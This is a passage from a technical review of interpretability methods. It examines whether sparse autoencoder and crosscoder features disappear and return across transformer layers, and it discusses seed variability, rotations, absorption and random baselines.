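| 3 | None | None | One latent on 1, 2; another on 3, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Suppose a match requires a Jaccard similarity of 0.95. In all three cases, layers 1 and 2 match, layers 4 and 5 match, and layer 3 matches neither layer 2 nor layer 4. The matches therefore show one latent disappearing after layer 2 and another appearing at layer 4, whether the same feature returned or an unrelated one replaced it.

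Comparing layers 2 and 4 separates return from replacement, since the Jaccard similarity is 1 for a return and 0 for a replacement. The similarity is also 1 in the split case, where the feature was present throughout and only the layer 3 SAE represented it differently. To recognise a split, a researcher has to look for partial matches at layer 3. Each of the two latents there has a necessity of 1 with the layer 2 latent, and together they fire on all four of its tokens. If layer 3 has no partial matches, its SAE may still have failed to learn the feature, so an apparent return needs a second check on that layer, such as a probe or another SAE.

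Comparing all pairs of layers, instead of only adjacent ones, is computationally feasible. Five layers have four adjacent pairs and ten pairs in total. The 12 layers of GPT-2 have 11 adjacent pairs and 66 in total, so comparing them all would increase the number of latent pairs that Balcells and colleagues compared from about 6.6 billion to about 40 billion.

Chaining adjacent matches is not a substitute. A one-to-one assignment has to send the layer 2 latent in the return case to some leftover latent at layer 3, and the chain then follows that one. Chains can also exaggerate persistence. Balcells and colleagues found a chain of six latents for panic at layers 0 to 5 of GPT-2, linked by correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. Correlations behave like cosines of angles, and in the worst case the angles add up:

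$$\cos\left(\sum_k \arccos r_k\right) \approx 0.64.$$

The first and last latents could therefore have a correlation as low as 0.64. With five links, each with a correlation of 0.95, even a positive correlation between the first and last latents would not be guaranteed. The real correlation for panic is probably much higher, but only a direct comparison of the two latents can confirm it.

### Direct comparisons over long distances

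Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's layer 0 directly with later layers. The number of layer 0 latents with a match fell from 114 at layer 1 to 67 at layer 4, 10 at layer 8, 1 at layer 10 and zero from layer 12 onwards. The count would have risen again if many latents had returned in their old directions near the output, so the lack of a rise is good evidence against such a return in Geneformer. A feature could still return along a new direction. Comparing when latents fire at layers 0 and 17 could find such cases, but Kendiukhov computed PMI only between layers 0 and 5, 5 and 11, and 11 and 17.

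In the same atlas, the share of latents that corresponded to known biological categories was about 59% at layer 0, 45% at layer 8 and 56% at layer 11. The share recovered because different latents fitted the categories, not because the layer 0 latents returned. Almost none of the layer 0 latents had a match at layer 10 or beyond. The groups of latents that fire together also had different themes, such as DNA replication and translation at layer 0, and cell differentiation and stress response at layer 11.

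Cao and colleagues tested distant layers in language models with a new measure based on optimal transport, a way of calculating the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. They represent a latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly and weight each token by the latent's value there. To compare latents $i$ and $j$, they look up the activations of all these tokens at one of the two layers, so that every token has a position in the same space. The distance between the latents is

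$$D(i,j) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{p,q} \gamma_{pq}\, c(x_p, x_q),$$

where $c(x_p, x_q)$ is the cost of moving weight from token $p$ to token $q$ and $\gamma_{pq}$ is the amount moved. If one latent has weights of 0.5 on "Paris" and 0.5 on "Rome", and the other has 0.75 and 0.25, the cheapest plan moves 0.25 from "Rome" to "Paris". With a cost of 4 between the two words, the distance is 1. Each latent is then matched with its nearest neighbour, and several latents can share the same one.

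The table gives the percentage of 100 sampled matches that a language model judged to be similar.

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – |
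| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

Optimal transport found more similar pairs than the decoder cosine in every test, but its lead was small in GPT-2 and large in Gemma. Comparing the tokens may matter more in Gemma because MLPs at different layers can activate on the same text but produce outputs in different directions. The published uncertainty ranges cover only the variation between repeated ratings of the same 100 pairs. Sampling 100 pairs adds a standard error of about 4 to 5 percentage points, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

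In GPT-2, direct SAE Match found more similar pairs than chained matching at both distances, and by a wide margin between layers 5 and 11. This could be because some features disappear in between and come back, or because errors accumulate along the chain. The results for Gemma are mixed.

The strongest hint that features return is the 34.8% between Gemma's first and last layers, which is no lower than the 33.6% between layers 12 and 25. The MLPs at the two ends often seem to respond to similar tokens. But Cao and colleagues did not look for the same latents in the middle layers, so there is no evidence that the latents were ever absent there. The ratings also depend on short captions of each latent's tokens, which may not distinguish a latent that detects a word from one that helps predict it.

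### Crosscoders

Matching after training can fail because two SAEs have divided the same activations differently. Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in October 2024, avoid this by learning the latents for several layers together. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a post about the GPT-2 study, describes the study's correlations as a way to estimate, with little compute, something similar to the life cycle of features in crosscoders.

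In the notation of Demou and colleagues, a crosscoder with an encoder $E_\ell$ and a decoder $D_\ell$ for each layer computes its shared latent values $z$ and its reconstructions as

$$z = S\left(\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell^{\top} x_\ell + b\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell\, z + b_\ell,$$

where $x_\ell$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$ and $S$ keeps only the strongest latents. Training minimises the average reconstruction error over the layers. Since each latent has a separate decoder direction at every layer, it can follow a feature that rotates with depth.

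In a crosscoder, a feature that returns should have long decoder vectors at the early and late layers and short ones in the middle. The training objective can also produce this pattern when two different features often occur together. For example, at the word "New", an early layer may represent the current word while a late layer represents the prediction "York". The crosscoder can use one latent for both, with decoder vectors that represent the first feature at early layers and the second at late ones.

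How strongly training favours merging two features into one latent depends on how it enforces sparsity. Suppose both features always occur together and each needs a decoder vector of length 1 at its own layer. A top-k crosscoder uses two of its $k$ places for separate latents but only one for a merged latent. If training penalises the joint length of each latent's decoder vectors, the total penalty is 2 for separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, for a merged one. If it penalises the sum of the lengths at each layer, the total is 2 either way. This fits the crosscoder results of Delisle and Tan, who found single-layer features only when the penalty summed the lengths. To test for merging, one could look at cases where one feature occurs without the other, such as "New ideas".

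The seed can also change which features a crosscoder learns, as the experiments with identical copies of a layer showed.

### Spreading latents over more layers

Demou and colleagues found that decoder lengths give a misleading picture of which layers a latent depends on. They trained crosscoders on eight neighbouring layers and set the activations of one layer at a time to zero. The average relative change in latent $i$ when layer $\ell$ is missing is

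$$S_{i,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|, \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell S_{i,\ell}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This functional coherence $c_i$ is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. In Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. The same ratio calculated from decoder lengths was above 7, so the crosscoder was using latents to rebuild layers that had little influence on whether those latents fired.

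Low functional coherence doesn't show that a feature is absent from the other layers. If the residual stream carries a feature unchanged through all eight layers, the encoder can read it at one layer without using the others. The low value could therefore come from persistent features, though Demou and colleagues regard it as a failure to learn cross-layer features.

The proposed alternative, the factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), builds the weights for all latents and layers from a shared set of smaller components, so a latent's weights at different layers are no longer independent. Training also hides each layer's activations with 5% probability and still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of the tokens are then missing at least one layer, which penalises latents that depend on a single layer.

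The table gives the average F1 score, in per cent, on six text classification tasks, using only the best latent for each class.

| Model | SAE on one layer | Standard crosscoder | Fmxcoder without masking | Fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

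The shared components produced the largest classification gains, about 11 to 31 points over the standard crosscoder, and reduced reconstruction error by roughly 30 to 50%. They did not raise functional coherence in Pythia-410M. Coherence roughly doubled only when Demou and colleagues added masking. Better classification therefore doesn't require latents that depend on more layers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

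The masked version also had 3 to 13 times as many latents that a language model rated as representing a coherent concept. In Gemma, latents for US states and cities or for supernatural beings depended on nearly all eight layers, while latents for digits or closing brackets depended on one.

Functional coherence depends partly on the training settings. In Pythia-410M, it rose steadily with the masking probability and reached about 4 at 10%, although the language model hadn't changed. If a latent depends on many layers under these conditions, those layers contain related information that the crosscoder was trained to combine, but not necessarily the same feature.

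The fmxcoder experiments don't test whether early features return near the output, because they cover only middle layers: 2 to 9 of 12 in GPT-2, 8 to 15 of 24 in the Pythia models and 9 to 16 of 26 in Gemma, counting from zero. A crosscoder would need to include both ends of the network to test this. Researchers could then encode the early, middle and late layers separately and check whether a latent fires on the same tokens in the early and late layers but not in the middle ones.

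## How much autoencoders disagree when depth is held fixed

Two SAEs trained on the same layer also learn different latents, so a low match rate between layers may have little to do with depth. To interpret a cross-layer score, a researcher first needs the score for two SAEs trained on the same layer.

### The same activations with different starting weights

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity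 of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Some latents are much more reproducible than others. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight, only about 1% would appear in only one SAE (0.58⁸).

A unique latent can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it fired. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. The absence of this latent from an SAE at layer 10 would be weak evidence that the model lacked the feature there.

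The pairing procedure hardly affects these results. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) paired each latent with its nearest neighbour in another SAE and repeated the comparison with a one-to-one assignment. The two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means the sets are identical.

Overlap also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with more latents or a larger k, and more overlap after longer training. Top-k SAEs overlapped less than ReLU SAEs. Overlap was also lower in the earlier layers and the last layer than in the middle, so some of the mismatch between SAEs from the two ends of a network would be there even without the difference in depth.

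SAEs that start from the same seed can match without having learned the same features. Balagansky and colleagues matched SAEs across layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive matching results probably depend on this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting values during training. Suppose a latent's directions at two layers each keep a cosine of 0.9 with their common starting point and otherwise move in unrelated ways. Their cosine with each other is then about 0.9² = 0.81, even if the layers have no feature in common.

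A shared seed could also help SAEs learn the same real features, by leading them to divide similar activations in the same way. A quick check is to count how often matched latents have the same index. With 16,384 latents, this would happen by chance in about one of every 16,384 matches.

### Comparing what matched latents do

Even a perfect match between decoder directions doesn't guarantee that two latents fire on the same inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared their effects instead, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change $\delta_i$ in the output. Li then did the same with the latent's match $\pi(i)$ in an SAE from another seed. The error is

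$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta_{\pi(i)} - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2},$$

summed over a set of images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second change in the right direction but half the size would just pass.

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | Same effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
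| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |

The second row is the setting in which Li developed the test, so it is less independent than the others.

Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When Li matched latents with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but permuted the matches. Li also copied SAEs, keeping the decoder directions but shuffling the encoders. All 640 pairs failed, although each had a decoder cosine of 1.

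A similar error can be calculated without running the later layers. It compares what the two latents add at the edited layer:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the latents' values across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the sizes of those values. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, this error can't fall below 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, even if the latents fire in perfect proportion. A cut-off of 0.25 on the layer error mispredicted the output test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three main settings. The usual matching threshold of 0.7 is therefore lenient if a match is supposed to mean that two latents do the same thing.

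The pass rates come from image models with ordinary ReLU SAEs and may not carry over to language models, though the same test would work there.

### An SAE that fails after a rotation

Two networks can also represent the same content in different coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters five times on a bracket-matching task, with the same fixed input and output weights each time. McCann then trained an SAE on one run and applied it at the same sites in the others. The average explained variance was negative at every site inside the network, and it was −6.56 in the worst case.

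Agreement looked much better when measured by decoder directions. When each run had its own SAE, at least 98% of latents at the late sites had a match with a cosine above 0.5. The average best cosine was 0.89.

McCann attributes the failed reconstructions to a rotation. In a two-dimensional example, one run represents three tokens as (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), and another as (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2). The second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so all distances between tokens are the same. But a ReLU latent that reads the first coordinate fires on the first token in one run and on the third token in the other.

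Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best undoes such a change. Put the centred activations of $n$ tokens in the rows of two matrices, $A$ for the first run and $B$ for the second. The method solves

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|BO - A\|_F^2.$$

The singular value decomposition $B^\top A = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives the solution, $R = UV^\top$. Because $R$ preserves lengths and angles, it can rotate or reflect the activations but can't stretch them or restore information that one run lacks.

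With one such rotation per pair of runs, McCann brought the explained variance to within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own run. The pattern was similar for nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M, where average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 before rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 after it.

The agreement between decoder directions is puzzling if this explanation is right. The fitted rotations in Pythia-70M looked like random ones, and a random rotation should turn the decoder directions too. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2, but the average was 0.91 to 0.93. The SAEs could agree this closely if they started from the same weights. If both kept a cosine of 0.96 with their starting directions, their cosine with each other would be about 0.92. Training each run's SAE from a different seed would test this conjecture.

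### What a rotation between layers would show

A feature's direction may drift from layer to layer. McCann measured a comparable drift during training. An SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M scored 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 on another checkpoint from the same run. After rotation, it scored 0.73.

If an early SAE fails on a middle layer but works there after a rotation, the model may have kept much of the content but changed its coordinates. The Pythia-12B study reports such an alignment only when comparing models of different sizes.

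A flexible fit can find agreement where none exists. A rotation in 5,120 dimensions has about 13 million free parameters. For two sets of unrelated random vectors with equal variance in all directions, the best rotation gives an overall cosine of roughly

$$0.85\sqrt{d/n}$$

on the tokens used to fit it, provided that the number of tokens $n$ is much larger than the dimension $d$. With 5,120 dimensions and the 26,074 exam questions of the Pythia-12B study, this is about 0.37. On new questions the expected cosine is zero. Researchers should therefore fit the rotation on some texts and score it on others. In McCann's small model, with only 64 dimensions and 1,024 sequences, overfitting is probably slight.

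An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, and testing on held-out texts doesn't rule this out. McCann tested the smaller SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. They scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the noise, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 on the rotated activations. Most of the improvement after rotation could therefore come from aligning the directions with the most variance.

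A shuffled control helps measure this. The researcher randomly re-pairs tokens between the two layers, fits a rotation to these false pairs and runs the SAE again. Any remaining success comes from the general shape of the activations, since the pairs no longer share content. McCann describes neither this control nor a test on held-out tokens.

Comparing firing patterns is a stricter test. McCann ran one SAE on two copies of Pythia-70M and correlated each latent's values between the copies across tokens. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Reconstruction was close to its maximum at most sites, but the latents recovered only part of their original firing patterns.

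Even a rotation that passes both controls can join two different features that often occur together, as a crosscoder can with "New" and "York".

### When a narrower latent takes over

A latent can also fail to fire because of absorption, in which a narrower latent fires in its place on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an example in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on most words that begin with "s" but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fires instead.

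Latent 1085 also supplies the missing information. Its decoder direction is about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but when Chanin and colleagues first took out its "starts with S" component, removing the rest had no significant effect.

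The sparsity penalty encourages this takeover. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate latents need values of 1 each to represent the word "short", for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a value of only √2, about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data in which one feature occurred only together with another, and the SAEs learned this lower-penalty solution. When the features were independent, the SAEs recovered them separately.

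Splitting is related but easier to detect. In layer 0 of Gemma, one latent responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L", and together they cover the broader "starts with L" feature. Absorption instead leaves a latent that appears to represent the whole feature but fails to respond to some tokens that have it.

Like splitting, absorption could make a feature seem to return when each layer has its own SAE. If only the middle layer's SAE had absorbed "starts with S" into its latent for "short", the feature would seem to disappear at that layer and return later. Adding up all active latents' contributions along the direction of a first-letter probe would show that the information was there throughout.

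But splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Li tried replacing latents with weighted combinations of all the latents in the other SAE. This only raised the number of passing pairs from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the setting with the most passes.

Even at a fixed layer, a feature can disappear and come back as the dictionary grows. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. In some hierarchies, such as those of places or species, larger SAEs lost a broad category that smaller ones had, and still larger ones recovered it. If middle layers contain more features than the layers at either end, dictionaries of equal size might lose broad categories only in the middle. Repeating the analysis with larger SAEs would test this.

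### Random networks and random dictionaries

A pattern that also appears in a network with random weights can't be evidence of something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description identified the tokens on which the latent fired.

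The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so a word had no consistent representation. A network can therefore produce latents with good descriptions without learning anything, as long as its input distinguishes words.

The latents themselves did differ. In trained networks, latents at later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens. They also cite two earlier studies in which SAEs did distinguish trained from random networks, one on one-layer language models and one on board games. Their conclusion is about the average scores, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing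 more from trained models.

A randomised copy of the model shows how much persistence across layers the architecture alone produces. Its residual stream still carries each token's vector to later layers, so a latent for one word can fire at several of them. But the copy may not reproduce every artefact. Untrained versions of Pythia-160M lack the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in the trained model, so they can't show whether that direction stops latents from firing in the middle layers.

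Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They froze either the encoder weights or the decoder directions at their random starting values. In a third version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near its start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
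|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Classification with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs with 160 active latents. The other rows are for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, at slightly different sparsity levels.

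The classification result is a reason for caution when a single latent seems to represent physics or law at some layer. This SAE had 73,728 latents, and among that many, some random ones will correlate with almost any subject. The results for the decoder kept near its random initialization are less surprising than they may seem, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that vector, which is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

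Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. Top-k SAEs recovered 43%. A rare feature could therefore be missing from one layer's SAE but present in another's, even if the model represents it equally well at both layers.

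Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about the instability. They argue that SAEs recover the most common features first, so SAEs trained under different conditions should still overlap. About 70% of the features in their SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance. These results address instability but not the random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

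### The floor and ceiling of a cross-layer score

Agreement between seeds at one layer gives a practical ceiling for matches between layers, and a control without shared content gives a floor. A researcher can then rescale the observed score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The ceiling has to come from the same layers and settings as the comparison. In Li's experiments with DINOv2, 20% of latents had a strong match between seeds at layer 6 and 51% at layer 11, although the SAEs had the same size and training procedure. Suppose 10% of the latents from some earlier layer have a match at layer 6 and 25% at layer 11. With a floor near zero, the adjusted scores are 50% and 49%. The apparent recovery would come entirely from the SAEs being more reproducible at layer 11. (When the two layers have different ceilings, the right value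 for a comparison between them probably lies somewhere in between, so the correction is approximate.)

The match rate of 2–3% between neighbouring layers of Geneformer is ambiguous in the same way. A rate of 2.5% would be about a sixteenth of the ceiling if autoencoders trained from two seeds on the same layer shared 40% of their latents, but half of the ceiling if they shared only 5%.

Reconstruction scores can leave almost no room to detect lost features. In McCann's small model, matched noise scored up to 0.98 and the original run about 0.99. In such cases, explained variance is a poor measure of whether features return, even after rotation.

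When a frozen SAE is tested on other layers, its result on the training layer serves as the upper bound. The lower bound is the overlap expected by chance between the texts on which a latent fires at an early layer and those on which it fires at a later one. If a feature returns at a later layer, the return should also appear with SAEs trained from several seeds.

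## Networks in which return or reuse is known from other evidence

An SAE's results on other layers would be easier to judge if researchers already knew whether anything in the network returns. In a few cases they can find out without an SAE, either by measuring how much information a state contains about the word at its own position or by studying networks that apply the same weights at every step, so that a unit at step 2 is the same unit at step 9.

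### Token identity under different training objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words and translating. The data, architecture and starting weights were the same each time. At each layer they collected 5 million states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between the token $W$ and its cluster $C$:

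$$I(W;C) = \sum_{w,c} p(w,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

If all 1,000 tokens were equally common and no cluster contained more than one of them, this would be about 10 bits. If every cluster mixed two tokens equally, it would be about 9 bits.

In the next-word model, information about the current token fell with depth. In the masked-word model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. The translation model lost much less of it.

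The training objectives explain the difference. At "salt" in "salt and pepper", a next-word model has to predict "and", so the identity of "salt" matters less and less in later layers. A masked-word model has to predict the word that belongs at that position. During training it predicts 15% of the tokens, most of which are masked and some of which are replaced with a random word. Since the visible word may be wrong, the model has to check it against the context.

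When a word was randomly replaced, for example "cat" with "table" in "the cat sat on the mat", information about the visible word ("table") fell with depth, while information about the original word ("cat") rose. In an intact sentence the two words are the same, so the curve dips and recovers. The recovered information is therefore at least partly a prediction, and Voita and colleagues suggest that the extra information comes from other tokens in the context. This is close to a return in the strict sense, but the word's identity disappears only partly in the middle layers, and the curve is an average over many tokens.

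This is better evidence than a frozen SAE can give. The researchers computed new clusters at every layer, so the dip can't come from an encoder that suits only one layer. The next-word model serves as a control, since it has the same architecture but shows no recovery. The researchers also checked, for 100 words, how many of the states closest to a given state belonged to the same word rather than a similar one ("is" and "was", for example), and this gave very similar results. The findings held for different data sets and starting weights. However, both methods depend on the largest differences between states, so they could miss a word whose identity survives as a small difference.

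### What a next-word model can recover

In a next-word model, attention only looks backwards. The state of token $x_t$ after the next block depends on its present state $h_t^{\ell}$ and on the states at earlier positions, which contain nothing about $x_t$ beyond what the preceding text already reveals. Once the preceding text $x_{<t}$ is fixed, the block has no other source of information about $x_t$, so

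$$I(x_t;\,h_t^{\ell+1} \mid x_{<t}) \;\le\; I(x_t;\,h_t^{\ell} \mid x_{<t}).$$

If the model erases a token's identity from that token's position, it can therefore recover from other positions only what the earlier tokens predict. In "New York", for example, the position of "New" can pass a prediction of "York" to the position of "York". A masked-word model can recover more, because positions on both sides of the token can attend to it and keep copies of its identity.

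In principle, a next-word model doesn't lose the token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different final-token states. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions and random starting weights. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they also found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from the states at any one layer, working from left to right and trying vocabulary items at each position until one reproduces the observed state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on the same result for GPT-2 and describes the difficulty as recovering the text efficiently.

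A feature that is "absent" from a middle layer of such a model is therefore absent only in a particular form, such as a direction that a linear probe can read. The layer may still contain the information in a form that is harder to use.

Pythia is trained to predict the next word, so its objective gives no reason to expect the identity of the current token to return in the final layers. If word-level features do become active again near the output, they should represent the next word.

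Pythia's separate input and output vectors make this harder to detect with an early SAE, because the direction that predicts a word may differ from the one the SAE learned for the word itself. Training may still have aligned the two sets of vectors. One could check this from the weights alone by comparing each token's input vector with its output vector. If they are nearly unrelated, late activity of the layer 0 SAE would be weak evidence that early lexical directions return for the final prediction.

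The subject of an exam question can disappear from the final token's state, and a later block can read it again from earlier positions, where words such as "sodium" are still available. The features in the Pythia-12B study could therefore return in the strict sense. But in at least one other model, the subject doesn't seem to disappear from the final position. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained separate decoders to reconstruct 16-token Wikipedia passages from the last token's state at six depths of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Topic preservation was stable from layer 10 to layer 20. Most measures of wording and sentence structure peaked around layer 10, and the recovery of names and other entities peaked at layer 15.

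### Recent measurements of token identity

Newer studies disagree about what happens to token identity in late layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, including Pythia-6.9B, to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, the accuracy of linear probes for the base form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth in all groups of models, though the large next-word models retained more of it than the others. Accuracy for inflection stayed around 0.9 or higher throughout.

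As a control, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same probes on those labels. The probes did about as well as they had on base forms, which means they were memorising which label goes with each word and hadn't found a representation of shared meaning. This matters little for the question of token identity, because a probe can only learn random labels if it can recognise the words.

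The inflection result is also relevant to the silent middle layers. Li and Subramani also found dominant components and very large activations in the middle layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, but the probes for inflection still worked there. A property can evidently stay readable through layers where a dominant component would disturb an SAE.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, report evidence for a partial return. They trained a separate linear map at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models to translate each state back into the input vector of its token. The maps worked best in the earliest layers and worst around mid-depth, then improved somewhat in later layers before getting worse again near the output.

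The recovery doesn't match the timing in Pythia-12B, where the latents return at the last block. It is also a recovery in how well the token can be read from the state. For the Llama and Gemma models, the inequality above means that later blocks can't restore an unpredictable token that the state had really lost. The dip could partly reflect how the probes were trained. Li and Subramani calculated their linear probes directly, while the maps of Rizwan and colleagues need step-by-step training, which a few very large coordinates can slow down. The tasks also differ, since one is to name a base form and the other is to pick the exact token from the whole vocabulary.

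*Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) reports a third pattern in OPT, another next-word model, in which tokens became easier to recover up to the middle layers and harder after that. A token's input vector already identifies it, so the early improvement probably reflects how well the recovery method works on each layer's states rather than how much information about the token they contain.

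In all three studies, token identity declines towards the output of next-word models, which agrees with Voita and colleagues. The recovery in masked-word models is less certain. The OPT study found a gradual decline from the first layer to the last in RoBERTa-large, a masked-word model, and the performance of Li and Subramani's base-form probes fell most steeply in the group that includes BERT. This may be because BERT and RoBERTa pass the top layer's output through another small network before predicting a word, so part of the recovery could happen there.

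### The same unit at every step

In an ordinary network, unit 40 of block 2 and unit 40 of block 9 share only their number. Networks that reuse their weights avoid this problem. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers whose layers each had their own weights with versions that ran one module several times. On the image collection CIFAR-10, a recurrent network with 12 million parameters and an effective depth of 15 did almost exactly as well as an ordinary one with 31 million parameters.

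To find out whether each filter worked at only one iteration, they ran 1,000 test images through the recurrent networks. A filter produces a map of values over the image. Let $n_{f,t}(x)$ be the number of positive values in the map of filter $f$ at iteration $t$ for image $x$. The relative activity is

$$r_{f,t}(x) = \frac{n_{f,t}(x)}{\max_s n_{f,s}(x)}.$$

In a network with five iterations, a large share of the filters had a relative activity of at least 0.2 even at their least active iteration. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared trained networks with an untrained one and concluded that the pattern in the trained networks is meaningful.

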